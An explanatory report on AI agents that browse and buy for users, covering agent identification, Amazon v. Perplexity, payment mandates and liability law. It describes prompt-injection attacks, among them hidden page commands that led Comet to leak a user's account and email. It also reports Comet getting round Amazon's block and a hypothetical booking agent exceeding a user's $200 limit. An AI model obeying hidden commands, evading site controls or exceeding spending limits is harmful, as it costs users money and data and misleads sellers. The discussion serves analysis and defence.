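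The older systems are also weakest when a message or call passes through intermediaries. Mailing lists can break email authentication, and Google exempts forwarded mail from its matching rule. Calls lose their signatures on older networks, and a phone company that sells through resellers may not know who the caller is. Agents routinely hand work to other agents, so a proof of identity that works only between two parties would not cover the step in the hotel case where the $200 limit was lost.

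## How websites receive agents: separate channels or the human interface

A hotel can take bookings from agents through its ordinary website, where an agent reads the pages made for guests and clicks the "Book" button. It can also build an agent channel, which is a separate interface for agents. A channel gives the hotel more control, but agents that can use the ordinary pages need it less.

### Clicking through pages or calling functions

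An agentic browser is a web browser with an AI agent built in. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an essay by a former Mozilla employee, explains how one works. The browser loads a page as usual, and a program inside it sends the page's content to an AI model, which normally runs on the provider's servers. The model returns an instruction, such as to click a button. The browser carries it out, and the cycle repeats. If the agent shares the user's login cookies, the website treats the agent's clicks as the user's. The site doesn't have to build anything or give permission for this to work.

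The older alternative is an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send structured requests to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a common way to find and use the functions a service offers. The hotel runs an MCP server, and an agent connects to it and requests a list of its tools. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the fields it needs. To book, the agent fills in the fields for the booking tool and calls it.

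The hotel might require every order to state the number of rooms, the highest acceptable price and whether the booking must be refundable. The booking agent would then have had to state the refund terms, but it could still have entered two rooms and $460.

#### Accuracy and cost

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer compared the routes in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (November 2025). They built four simulated online shops and had agents attempt the same tasks, from finding a product to checking out, through different interfaces. One group of agents browsed the shops' web pages. The others used an MCP server, a question-answering interface called NLWeb, or a searchable copy of the shops' content collected in advance.

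| Interface | Accuracy (F1) | Text processed per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.67 | About 241,000 tokens | 291 seconds |
| The three alternatives | 0.75 to 0.77 | 47,000 to 140,000 tokens | 50 to 62 seconds |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when an agent misses correct products or returns wrong ones. AI companies charge for their models by the token, which here means a fragment of text, not an access token.

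The models in this test, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now more than a year old. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on web pages, so the gap in accuracy may have narrowed. The gap in time and cost is likely to last longer, because an agent that browses must load and interpret several pages to get what a single function call returns. The test also used simulated shops, so the agents did not have to get past a real retailer's bot filters.

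Earlier results are mainly of historical interest, because the best agents of the time failed at most of the tasks in WebArena, a set of test websites, with or without APIs. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that agents able to use both APIs and web pages completed 38.9% of the tasks, over 24 percentage points more than agents that could only browse.

#### Hidden instructions

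Hiding commands in a web page, known as prompt injection, works because an AI model receives its user's instructions and the page as one stream of text and does not reliably separate them. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a travel site that lists many owners' properties. One owner could make agents choose their property over the others by hiding a command in a photo of a room, where people would not see it.

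The damage can spread beyond one booking if the agent is logged in elsewhere. The browser company Brave demonstrated an attack on Comet, an agentic browser made by the AI company Perplexity. When the user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page containing hidden commands, the attacker gained access to the user's Perplexity account and email from their Gmail.

A separate channel can reduce this exposure. A reply that contains only a price, a date and a room type leaves an attacker little space for commands, and a token that works only for the hotel's booking service can't open the user's email. But many useful replies include free text, such as guest reviews, which can carry the same hidden commands as a web page. The model also reads the tool descriptions on an MCP server, so a dishonest operator can put commands there.

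#### Rules and closure

The hotel can require a credential to enter its channel, limit how many orders each operator sends, and demand a deposit for large bookings. If agents start to malfunction, it can close the channel while guests continue to book through the website.

To apply such rules on its ordinary pages, the hotel must distinguish agents from people. It could look at the internet address a request comes from, or at the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser or other software making the request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains why both are poor evidence. Anyone can copy another program's user-agent string, and an internet address may belong to a cloud company that rents the same machines to many customers. Identifying agents by secret passwords would again require a separate agreement between every operator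 and every website.

### Web Bot Auth

Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, propose that agents sign their requests instead. Their protocol is known as Web Bot Auth, after the IETF working group developing it. An agent can use it on ordinary web pages as well as in a separate channel, so a site could admit agents to the pages people use and still apply different rules to agents.

If the booking firm adopted it, a booking would go as follows:

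1. The firm creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory, a short file at a fixed location on its own domain, booking-firm.example. Each key in the file has an ID, which is a hash of the key.
2. The agent prepares its request to the hotel. It signs at least the hotel's domain name and the address of the firm's directory, along with the times at which the signature was created and expires.
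3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers, which are lines of information that accompany a web request.
4. The hotel's server reads the directory's address and fetches the file, unless it has a recent copy. It finds the key with the matching ID and uses it to check the signature.
5. If the check succeeds, the hotel applies whatever policy it has for that address. It might accept the order, limit the number of requests or refuse them all.

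| Header | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The address under which the firm publishes its keys |
| Signature-Input | A list of the parts the agent signed, the creation and expiry times, the key's ID and the label "web-bot-auth" |
| Signature | The signature itself |

The hotel must not rely on the address in the Signature-Agent header until it has made this check, since any program can write any address there. It must also record which directory each key came from. Otherwise, a fraudster could publish a key in his own directory, wait for the hotel to store it, and then sign requests that name the booking firm's directory. The hotel would recognise the key and wrongly attribute the requests to the firm.

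#### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the listed parts of the request. If the address is a domain's standard directory, whoever runs the domain vouches for the key. This does not quite prove which company operates the agent, because the hotel would still have to find out who owns booking-firm.example. Meunier and Major state that a signature does not show who operates an agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

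The protocol also does not identify the user or record what she allowed the agent to do. Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individual people, because the keys could be used to track them. If several parties handle a request, each can add a signature, but the signatures do not show that one party delegated the job to another. The hotel would learn that the order came from the booking firm's agent, but it would learn nothing about the first agent or the $200 limit.

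The signature may not even cover the order itself. The minimum signature covers the hotel's domain name but not the page requested, the type of request or the content sent. Anyone who obtains a copy of such a signature can attach it to a different request to the same hotel until it expires, so a signature from a harmless room search could accompany a fraudulent booking. Agents can prevent this by signing more of the request, including a hash of its content, but the protocol does not require it. It recommends only that signatures expire within 24 hours.

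There is also no quick way to cancel a stolen key. The firm can remove the key from its directory, but each website will keep accepting it until that site next refreshes its copy of the directory.

Web Bot Auth is still useful to a hotel that wants to recognise an operator it has dealt with before. The operator can change its keys without losing its reputation, which is attached to its address. But an operator that ruins the reputation of one address can move to another, as with email domains. Meunier and Major say the protocol is for honest agents that want sites to recognise them, and that a site learns nothing about a visitor from the absence of a signature.

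The protocol was still being standardized in September 2026. According to the IETF's record, a working group adopted Meunier and Major's text on 1 September, but the group could still change it.

#### How many agents identify themselves

Few developers document any way for a website to recognise their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) reviewed 30 prominent agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Only seven had published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a site could check. These figures cover only what developers have documented, so they would not count an agent that identifies itself if its developer hasn't said so publicly. They also predate the most important legal ruling on the subject.

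### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began over an agent that did not identify itself. In November 2024, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, partly because customers could have trouble returning goods bought through someone else's account. According to Amazon's lawyer in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies reached terms.

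The agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, called the Assistant, shopped on Amazon through the user's own account. Comet sent the same user-agent string as Google Chrome, so Amazon could not easily distinguish the Assistant from a customer. In August 2025 Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, as Amazon's conditions of use require. Perplexity refused, and Amazon installed a block. Kaba writes that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the block.

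Amazon sent its demand on 31 October and sued on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Perplexity replied in a blog post called "Bullying is Not Innovation". According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Perplexity said that users' login details stayed on their own devices. It also said that easier shopping would bring Amazon more sales.

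#### The March injunction

On 9 March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal district judge in California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. Perplexity's users had allowed the Assistant into their accounts, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out. Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win because a user's permission could not replace Amazon's own.

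The order barred Perplexity from using agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and required it to delete the customer data it had collected there, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity appealed the next day, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold just before it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

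#### The August reversal

On 4 August three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously cancelled the injunction. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The judges concluded that Amazon would probably fail on the first point, because Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers at all.

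The judges' reasoning depends on how Comet works. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the browser to carry out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the judges found the clearest account of this in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

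The argument has three steps. First, the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person or an organisation, and the Assistant is neither. The court called it "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Second, the US Supreme Court has interpreted accessing a computer as entering it, and receiving screenshots and sending back instructions does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers. Third, the user is the one who enters them, with the Assistant's help.

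Amazon had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the same court held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. But the judges in that case focused on permission and assumed that the company was the one accessing the computers, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. The judges in Amazon's case also applied the rule that courts should read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for sending an agent to their own accounts.

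Amazon also failed to establish the other grounds for an injunction. According to HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence, the judges found Amazon's evidence of harm abstract, and Amazon's expert had been unable to fully reproduce the claimed security risks. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court's view that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

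Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. The court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

#### Is the user really the one with access?

Amazon's best reply was that the user could not be the only one accessing the store. Its lawyer told the judges that the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer.

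Educated Guesswork answers that the connection is a commercial choice. Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs entirely on the user's computer, and the agent could still shop without the connection. Amazon would probably object just as much. But the essay also gives an example that supports Amazon. If a software company sent its own commands through a customer's browser without the customer asking for anything, the requests would come from the customer's computer, but most engineers would say that the company was accessing the site.

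Both examples suggest that the browser's location is a poor guide to who is responsible. A better test would be who decided on the action. In ordinary shopping the user decides to buy something from Amazon, which supports the court's conclusion, but the model may choose the product and the seller. The judges did not have to settle how much an agent can decide before its developer becomes responsible, and they acknowledged that the facts could be different with a more autonomous system.

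### What sites can still do

The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Their ruling leaves several questions open, and because it concerns a preliminary injunction, Amazon's claims continue in the district court.

When the browser runs in the agent company's data centre instead of on the user's computer, the company's servers contact Amazon directly. Ropes & Gray warns that a court might treat this as access by the company. If so, the law would favour agents that run on users' own machines, which are often harder for a site to identify because their requests come from home internet addresses, mixed in with people's own requests. These agents are also harder to fit into Web Bot Auth. A company that put its private key on every customer's computer could not keep the key secret, so it would have to sign each request from its own servers or give each copy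 of the browser its own key.

The court also did not decide whether a user's permission can override a site's refusal. Chesney had ruled on that question, but the appeals court stopped at the earlier question of who had access, as the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, points out. The judges also left open whether Comet should have stopped presenting itself as Chrome.

Contract law may prove more useful to websites. In a footnote, the judges said that Amazon could still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, a data company, as a precedent. The Ninth Circuit ruled that hiQ's collection of public LinkedIn pages was not hacking, but the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

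A contract binds only those who agreed to it, and in Comet's case that is most clearly the customer. Amazon could close customers' accounts or, in theory, sue them, though few retailers want to sue their customers. Some of the evidence would also be on the agent company's servers, as HaystackID notes, and neither the retailer nor the customer controls those. In comments added to McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against the maker of ticket-buying software on several legal theories. Amazon might similarly be able to hold Perplexity liable without relying on its contracts with customers.

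On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relied on contract law and accused the company of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, Amazon had started to block Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords without seeing them.

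The ruling therefore removes one threat that sites could use to push agents into a separate channel, at least for agents that work through the user's browser. Sites still don't have to admit these agents. They can block them, limit their requests or require a fresh login before a purchase, although Comet's update in August 2025 shows that a block may not last long.

### User choice and site control

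Supporters of user choice see an agent as a newer kind of browser. People already use software to block adverts, translate pages or enlarge text without asking the site. Educated Guesswork warns that if a site could ban agents through its terms and hold their makers responsible, it could do the same to browsers with ad blockers. The essay also partly defends Comet for identifying itself as Chrome. Other browsers, such as Vivaldi and Brave, often do the same because many sites disable features for browsers they don't recognise.

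Competition strengthens this case. Amazon charges sellers to place their products high in its search results, and an agent can ignore those placements. Amazon also has a shopping assistant, Rufus, and a tool, "Buy For Me," that buys from other brands. A rule that let Amazon exclude rival agents would protect its advertising income and its own agents as well as its customers.

Amazon's case for control is strong in part, but its argument that agents spoil a carefully designed shopping experience is weak. Kaba complains that Comet may miss the best price and does not offer to add an item to an existing delivery. These are real drawbacks, but they mainly affect customers, who chose Comet and can stop using it.

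The security argument is stronger. Kaba cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet to steal data, and a store that cannot recognise an agent cannot watch it more closely or warn its user. A hijacked agent might also buy goods for a thief or post false reviews, which would hurt sellers and other customers. Educated Guesswork accepts that such attacks can happen but doubts that they are worse than attacks through ordinary browser flaws, over which no retailer has sued a browser maker. That comparison is a little too generous to agents, because browser makers can usually fix a flaw once they find it, while nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection.

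Security is a better reason to ask agents to identify themselves than to keep them out, but a site can use that identification to block them. According to Ropes & Gray, the identifying string that Perplexity refused to send would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. Cooley reports that Amazon's terms also confined agents to the public parts of the store, so an agent that followed the rules could not have shopped from a customer's account. An operator in that position loses its whole service if it identifies its agent.

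### Will agents use a channel if they don't have to?

Separate channels were more useful when agents were bad at using websites, but that advantage shrinks as agents improve. An agent that handles human pages well can visit any shop, whereas a channel works only where a site has built one, and some sites offer much less through it. Amazon has an API for partners who refer customers to it, but Educated Guesswork notes that the API's terms forbid apps that imitate Amazon's own shopping app.

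Channels are still faster and cheaper than browsing. In the test by Steiner and colleagues, browsing took about five times as long as the alternatives. A company running millions of errands has good reason to save that time where it can, and may also prefer a route that sites won't suddenly block. Someone booking one hotel room, though, may not care whether the agent takes one minute or five.

Agents will probably use channels where these are at least as good as the website, and use web pages elsewhere. A hotel that wants more bookings can attract agents to its channel by showing every room there at the same price as on its website. A store that earns money from what people see while they browse has less reason to offer a good channel. It could instead make its web pages harder for agents to use by adding more puzzles and identity checks, but its human customers would have to get through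 them too.

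## Proving what a user authorised an agent to buy, and who pays when it goes wrong

An agent usually pays for a hotel room with the user's card, whether it books through a separate channel or the hotel's ordinary pages. Card payments already have rules for reversing charges and dividing losses, but those rules are written for purchases chosen by the cardholder or a thief, not by an agent acting for the cardholder.

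### An ordinary card payment

Five parties take part when a guest pays for a hotel room online by card: the guest, the bank that issued her card, the hotel, the hotel's payment processor, and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which connects her bank to the processor.

1. The guest enters her card details, and the hotel sends them to its processor with the amount.
2. The processor forwards the request through the network to her bank.
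3. Her bank checks that the card is valid, that she has enough money or credit, and that the purchase doesn't look like fraud. It may ask her to confirm in its app, through a system called 3-D Secure.
4. The bank's answer travels back the same way, and the money follows later.

If the guest disputes the charge, her bank can reverse it through the network. This is called a chargeback. The hotel can contest it with evidence, such as a record that she clicked "Book" after seeing the refund terms.

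A guest's bank normally sees the amount and the hotel's name but not the number of rooms, while the hotel sees the order but not what she wanted. That is enough when she picks the room and pays for it herself. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* points out that an agent may buy hours or days after it was given instructions. A valid card number then shows only that the agent had access to the card.

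### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give shops and banks better evidence. The current version, 0.2, dates from April 2026. It relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user authorised an agent to buy or pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification, defines two of them. (Descriptions of the first version refer to intent, cart and payment mandates instead.)

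| Mandate | What it records | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | The items the agent may buy, and from whom | The shop |
| Payment Mandate | The amount, the payee and the card or account | The credential provider, the card network and the shop's payment processor |

A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details. Splitting the record into two mandates keeps the bank's side from learning what the user bought. The shop signs the order first, and both finished mandates contain a hash of that signed order. This links the mandates, so a thief who steals a payment approval cannot attach it to a different order.

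The user gives her approval on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that ordinary software controls. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that no AI model is involved because the designers assume nobody can prevent prompt injection, and so treat every model as a potential attacker. The screen could belong to the user's bank, her phone's wallet or a separate part of the agent's own app.

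The signature can come from a credential that the user holds or from the company that provides the agent. The second arrangement is simpler, but it weakens the evidence if the user blames that company for a bad purchase, because the company signed the record of what she approved.

#### When the user is absent

A user who is present sees the finished order and approves it. This adds little to an ordinary checkout, which the specification often accepts as a substitute. The mandates matter more when she tells the agent what to buy and then leaves:

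1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, which set limits instead of describing a finished order. Each contains the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it.
2. The user reads the limits on the trusted surface and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The open mandates now carry a signature.
3. The agent finds a room. The hotel signs the order and sends it to the agent.
4. The agent writes two "closed" mandates for this particular order and signs them with its own key.
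5. The credential provider compares the closed Payment Mandate with the user's limits. If the payment fits, it releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The hotel compares the order with the limits in the Checkout Mandate, then passes the token to its processor, which checks that the token belongs to this order.
7. The hotel and the processor return signed receipts.

Ordinary software has to make all of these comparisons, so a persuasive message cannot override a limit. If the software doesn't recognise a limit, it must treat the check as failed. The hotel can then ask the user to come back and approve the order herself.

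### One refundable room for up to $200

In the hotel case, the limits in the two open mandates might look like this, with some fields left out:

```
Checkout Mandate
  { "type": "checkout.line_items",
    "items": [ { "acceptable_items": [ "double-refundable" ],
                 "quantity": 1 } ] }
  { "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
    "allowed": [ "Grand Hotel" ] }

Payment Mandate
  { "type": "payment.amount_range",
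    "currency": "USD", "max": 20000 }
  { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
    "allowed": [ "Grand Hotel" ] }
```

The maximum of 20000 is in cents, so the agent can spend up to $200. AP2's documentation could cause confusion, because it defines the field as a whole number of cents but writes 100.50 in one of its examples. Software that read the maximum as dollars would let the agent spend $20,000.

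The case also has a second agent, the booking agent, and AP2 does not yet cover handing a mandate from one agent to another. The booking agent cannot use a mandate that contains the first agent's key, so suppose the first agent keeps the mandates and the booking agent only brings back an order for approval.

| What the user asked for | The order | Can software detect the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| At most $200 | $460 | Yes. The credential provider refuses to release a payment token |
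| One room | Two rooms | Yes. The hotel's software finds that the quantity is wrong |
| A refundable room | Non-refundable rooms | Only if the hotel lists refundable and non-refundable rates as different items |
| "Somewhere nice" | A hotel the user hates | No |

The booking agent could not have got around the limit by splitting the order, since each room cost $230, which was already over it. Two separate orders for $190 rooms would be harder to stop, because each would be within the limit. Under AP2, the agent is not supposed to reuse an open mandate unless the shop or bank has rejected the first attempt. Compliance with this rule depends partly on the agent's software. Credential providers and payment processors may refuse a second payment under the same mandate, but the specification doesn't require them to.

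None of AP2's standard limits covers refund terms. Developers can define a new limit, but a hotel whose software didn't support it would have to refuse the order. The user would avoid a bad booking but would have to approve the room herself.

#### Vague instructions

A mandate has no field for a vague request such as "somewhere nice", so the agent has to turn the phrase into a list of particular rooms. AP2 doesn't specify how. The documentation requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks the user wants, and she must approve before it buys anything. If she approves a list of forty rooms after glancing at only the first three, the mandate will still show that she agreed to all forty.

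Her original words may survive only in a chat log that neither the hotel nor the bank holds. The mandate can then count against her in a dispute, because it turns the agent's interpretation into something she signed. But it can also help her catch a misunderstanding. If she reads "$200 in total, including tax" on a screen, she may notice that she meant $200 a night while the mistake is still easy to fix.

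### The rival schemes

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which Google helped develop, is the closest to AP2. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* describes a tamper-resistant record that links the user's identity and instructions to the agent's action, and that the user, shop and bank could all consult in a dispute.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol addresses the narrower problem of letting a shop recognise an agent. The agent signs its web requests using the same method as Web Bot Auth. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* contrasts this with AP2, which also records what the user authorised and on what conditions. In November 2026 Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

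OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) uses the shop's existing checkout. The shop keeps the official version of the order, and the agent receives a payment token that works only for a set amount, currency, shop, checkout session and period. A token capped at $200 would have blocked the $460 charge, just as a mandate would have. But those limits don't cover refund terms or the number of rooms, so they would not have stopped the agent from booking two non-refundable rooms at $95 each.

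A shop may have to support several of these schemes. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises shops not to wait for one protocol to win, because there probably won't be a single winner. The companies involved seem to agree, since Ant International, Visa and Mastercard were working in September 2026 to make their agent protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*).

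#### The FIDO Alliance and EMVCo

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passwordless logins, is the most likely source of a common standard. It announced work on one on 28 April, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Google has transferred ownership of AP2 to the alliance, and says in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that this will keep the protocol independent of any one platform.

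One FIDO group is working on how agents prove that a user has delegated authority to them, and another is working on payments. Neither donated design is a FIDO standard yet. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the specifications as still in development and the donated designs as a foundation that the payments group will evaluate and develop further.

EMVCo, which writes technical specifications for card payments, is working on how to track an agent's spending against a limit, which signatures alone cannot do. If a user lets her agent spend up to $1,000 a year on groceries, the mandate she signed in January doesn't show how much the agent has spent by October, so someone has to keep a running total. AP2 has a budget limit but leaves the counting to whoever checks the mandate.

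EMVCo proposes shared "Intent Services", where the parties to a payment could register what a user authorised, look it up and update it. A draft was open for comment until 30 September 2026. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* notes that nobody has to adopt the services yet. A shared record would make budgets and disputes easier to manage, but it would also collect users' shopping plans in one more place, which AP2's split mandates were meant to avoid.

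### What security researchers have found

An attacker can misuse a mandate without forging it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to the current version of AP2 and rates eight as high-risk in at least one of the five ways a company might deploy it. Many of the threats arise before anyone signs, when the agent reads product descriptions, results from its tools and messages from other agents. If false information leads the agent to draft a mandate for an overpriced room and the user approves it, the later checks will all pass.

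Aviv and colleagues could not find a complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own. Their demonstrations cover all eight high-risk threats and show that the attacks can work, but not how well a large bank's fraud controls would stop them.

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for faults in the rules themselves. It modelled AP2, ACP and two protocols for paying over the web, x402 and MPP, mathematically. A program called Tamarin then searched each model for a sequence of messages that would break a stated rule, such as "one approval leads to at most one payment". Of the 86 cases, 46 were known or calibration cases that the analysis reproduced, and 40 were inconsistencies that nobody had documented.

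Many of the faults appear only when steps combine. For example, an agent might retry a payment while the first attempt is still going through. Each step is valid, but the outcome is not what the user authorised. Jiang and colleagues also devised a small fix for each fault and checked that it worked in the model. They confirmed ten of the findings outside the models, so the figure of 40 is better read as a count of repairs to make than of ways to steal money today.

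### How much agents buy

The largest published figure comes from x402, which lets a program pay for a web resource such as data. Its backers reported more than 75 million transactions in 30 days, according to Jiang and colleagues. This is the number of payments, not the amount paid, and it is weak evidence about agents that book hotels.

Users are wary of letting agents pay. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

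No one appears to have published a dispute rate for agents' purchases, but the law firm Ashurst warns that shops and payment companies may soon see more refunds and chargebacks when agents don't perform as expected. For now, the argument about who should pay rests on laws written with people in mind.

### When a wrong purchase still counts as authorised

In the United States, a user's strongest protection covers unauthorised payments. If a thief uses her credit card, she owes at most $50. The same limit applies to a lost or stolen debit card if she reports it within two business days, and it rises if she waits. An agent's mistake probably doesn't count as an unauthorised payment, in which case these limits wouldn't apply.

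Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and transfers from bank accounts. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm alert from June, explains that a payment is presumed authorised if the user gave the agent her payment credentials, even if the agent did something she never intended. The same rule applies between people. Someone who lends a friend her debit card to buy lunch can't make the bank refund the shoes the friend also bought. She can tell the bank that the friend no longer has permission, but this protects her only from later purchases.

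Under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, a credit card payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the user's own conduct gives the shop good reason to believe that someone is allowed to act for her. According to Goodwin, the standard is arguably broad enough to cover an agent that goes beyond its instructions. If the user connected her card to an agent and told it to book a hotel, the hotel could reasonably accept the agent's order.

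The user's best reply is that software isn't a person and so cannot have authority. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling chargebacks, notes that Regulation E does not address whether an agent counts as a person with authority to transfer funds, and that the authority test in Regulation Z is untested for AI agents. But the reply could backfire if a court treated the agent as the user's tool, because the user would then count as having made the purchase herself. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping assistant this way, though in a ruling about a hacking law, not payments.

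Regulators have not settled the matter. Chargeflow found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) as of November 2026. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) also says it is uncertain how the law applies to agents' payments.

Banks worry about the opposite outcome. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that they could unwittingly insure agents' mistakes, because Regulation E also makes them correct an "incorrect" transfer. A user could argue that $460 was the wrong amount. Her bank would answer that it transferred exactly what the agent requested, which seems the stronger argument because the mistake happened before the bank was involved.

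#### When someone tricks the agent

Whether the user can get a refund may depend on who makes the final payment. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a transfer as unauthorised if a fraudster makes it with login details that he stole or tricked someone into revealing. If hidden text on a web page causes an agent to reveal the user's bank password, and a fraudster then uses it to transfer money, the user has a good case for a refund.

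The same text might instead persuade the agent to send the money itself. That looks more like an ordinary scam, in which the victim makes the payment. *Statement for the Record* (Rust, 2026), written for the Consumer Federation of America, explains that such payments through apps and wire transfers count as authorised, and that any relief for victims is voluntary. The user has lost as much and been no more careless, but she may have no right to get the money back.

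| What happened | Likely status under US rules | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the card number directly | Unauthorised | The bank or the shop, apart from a small sum |
| The agent books two rooms instead of one | Probably authorised | The user, unless the hotel or an operator refunds her |
| Hidden text makes the agent pay a scammer | Unsettled, but the bank can argue that it is authorised | The user, unless the bank chooses to help |
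| The agent follows a vague instruction and she dislikes the result | Authorised | The user |

#### What a mandate would change

A mandate could help the user when an agent exceeds its limits. A hotel that has received a Checkout Mandate for one room cannot easily claim that it thought the agent was allowed to book two. The $200 limit is in the Payment Mandate, which the hotel may never see, so responsibility for failing to catch a breach of it would more naturally fall on the credential provider or the payment processor.

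According to AP2's documentation, mandates provide evidence to help payment networks assign liability, but AP2 does not assign it itself and leaves handling disputes to others. Investigators would also have to combine the two halves of the record, which different companies hold. The specification says an automatic way to retrieve the Checkout Mandate would be very useful, but does not provide one.

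### Chargebacks

Credit card users can also dispute some purchases under the Truth in Lending Act, even when they authorised the payment, and card networks' own rules allow chargebacks for goods that never arrived or did not match their description. These routes suit complaints about the seller. In the hotel case, though, the hotel supplied the two non-refundable rooms that the booking agent ordered, so it could show that it kept its side of the agreement.

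Chargebacks also tend not to take money from the company that made the mistake. They move money between the user's bank and the shop's side, and an agent's operator usually belongs to neither. If the user wins the dispute, the hotel loses $460 for filling an apparently valid order, and if not, she bears the loss. The booking firm pays only if it charged her card itself and then paid the hotel, because the card network would then treat the firm as the shop. Otherwise, the user or the hotel has to pursue the firm outside the payment system.

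Mandates could make these disputes easier to judge. PYMNTS suggests that settling a dispute over an agent's purchase may require a record of what the user told the agent, how long its authority lasted and whether the purchase stayed within its limits. But even with better evidence, operators will not bear the losses unless the networks change their rules or shops get operators to accept liability by contract.

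### European payment law

Under PSD2, the current EU payments directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she had agreed with her bank. The bank must promptly refund an unauthorised payment, and the payer usually bears no more than €50 of the loss unless she was grossly negligent or dishonest. A record that someone used her credentials does not necessarily prove that she authorised the payment, so the bank may have to provide other evidence.

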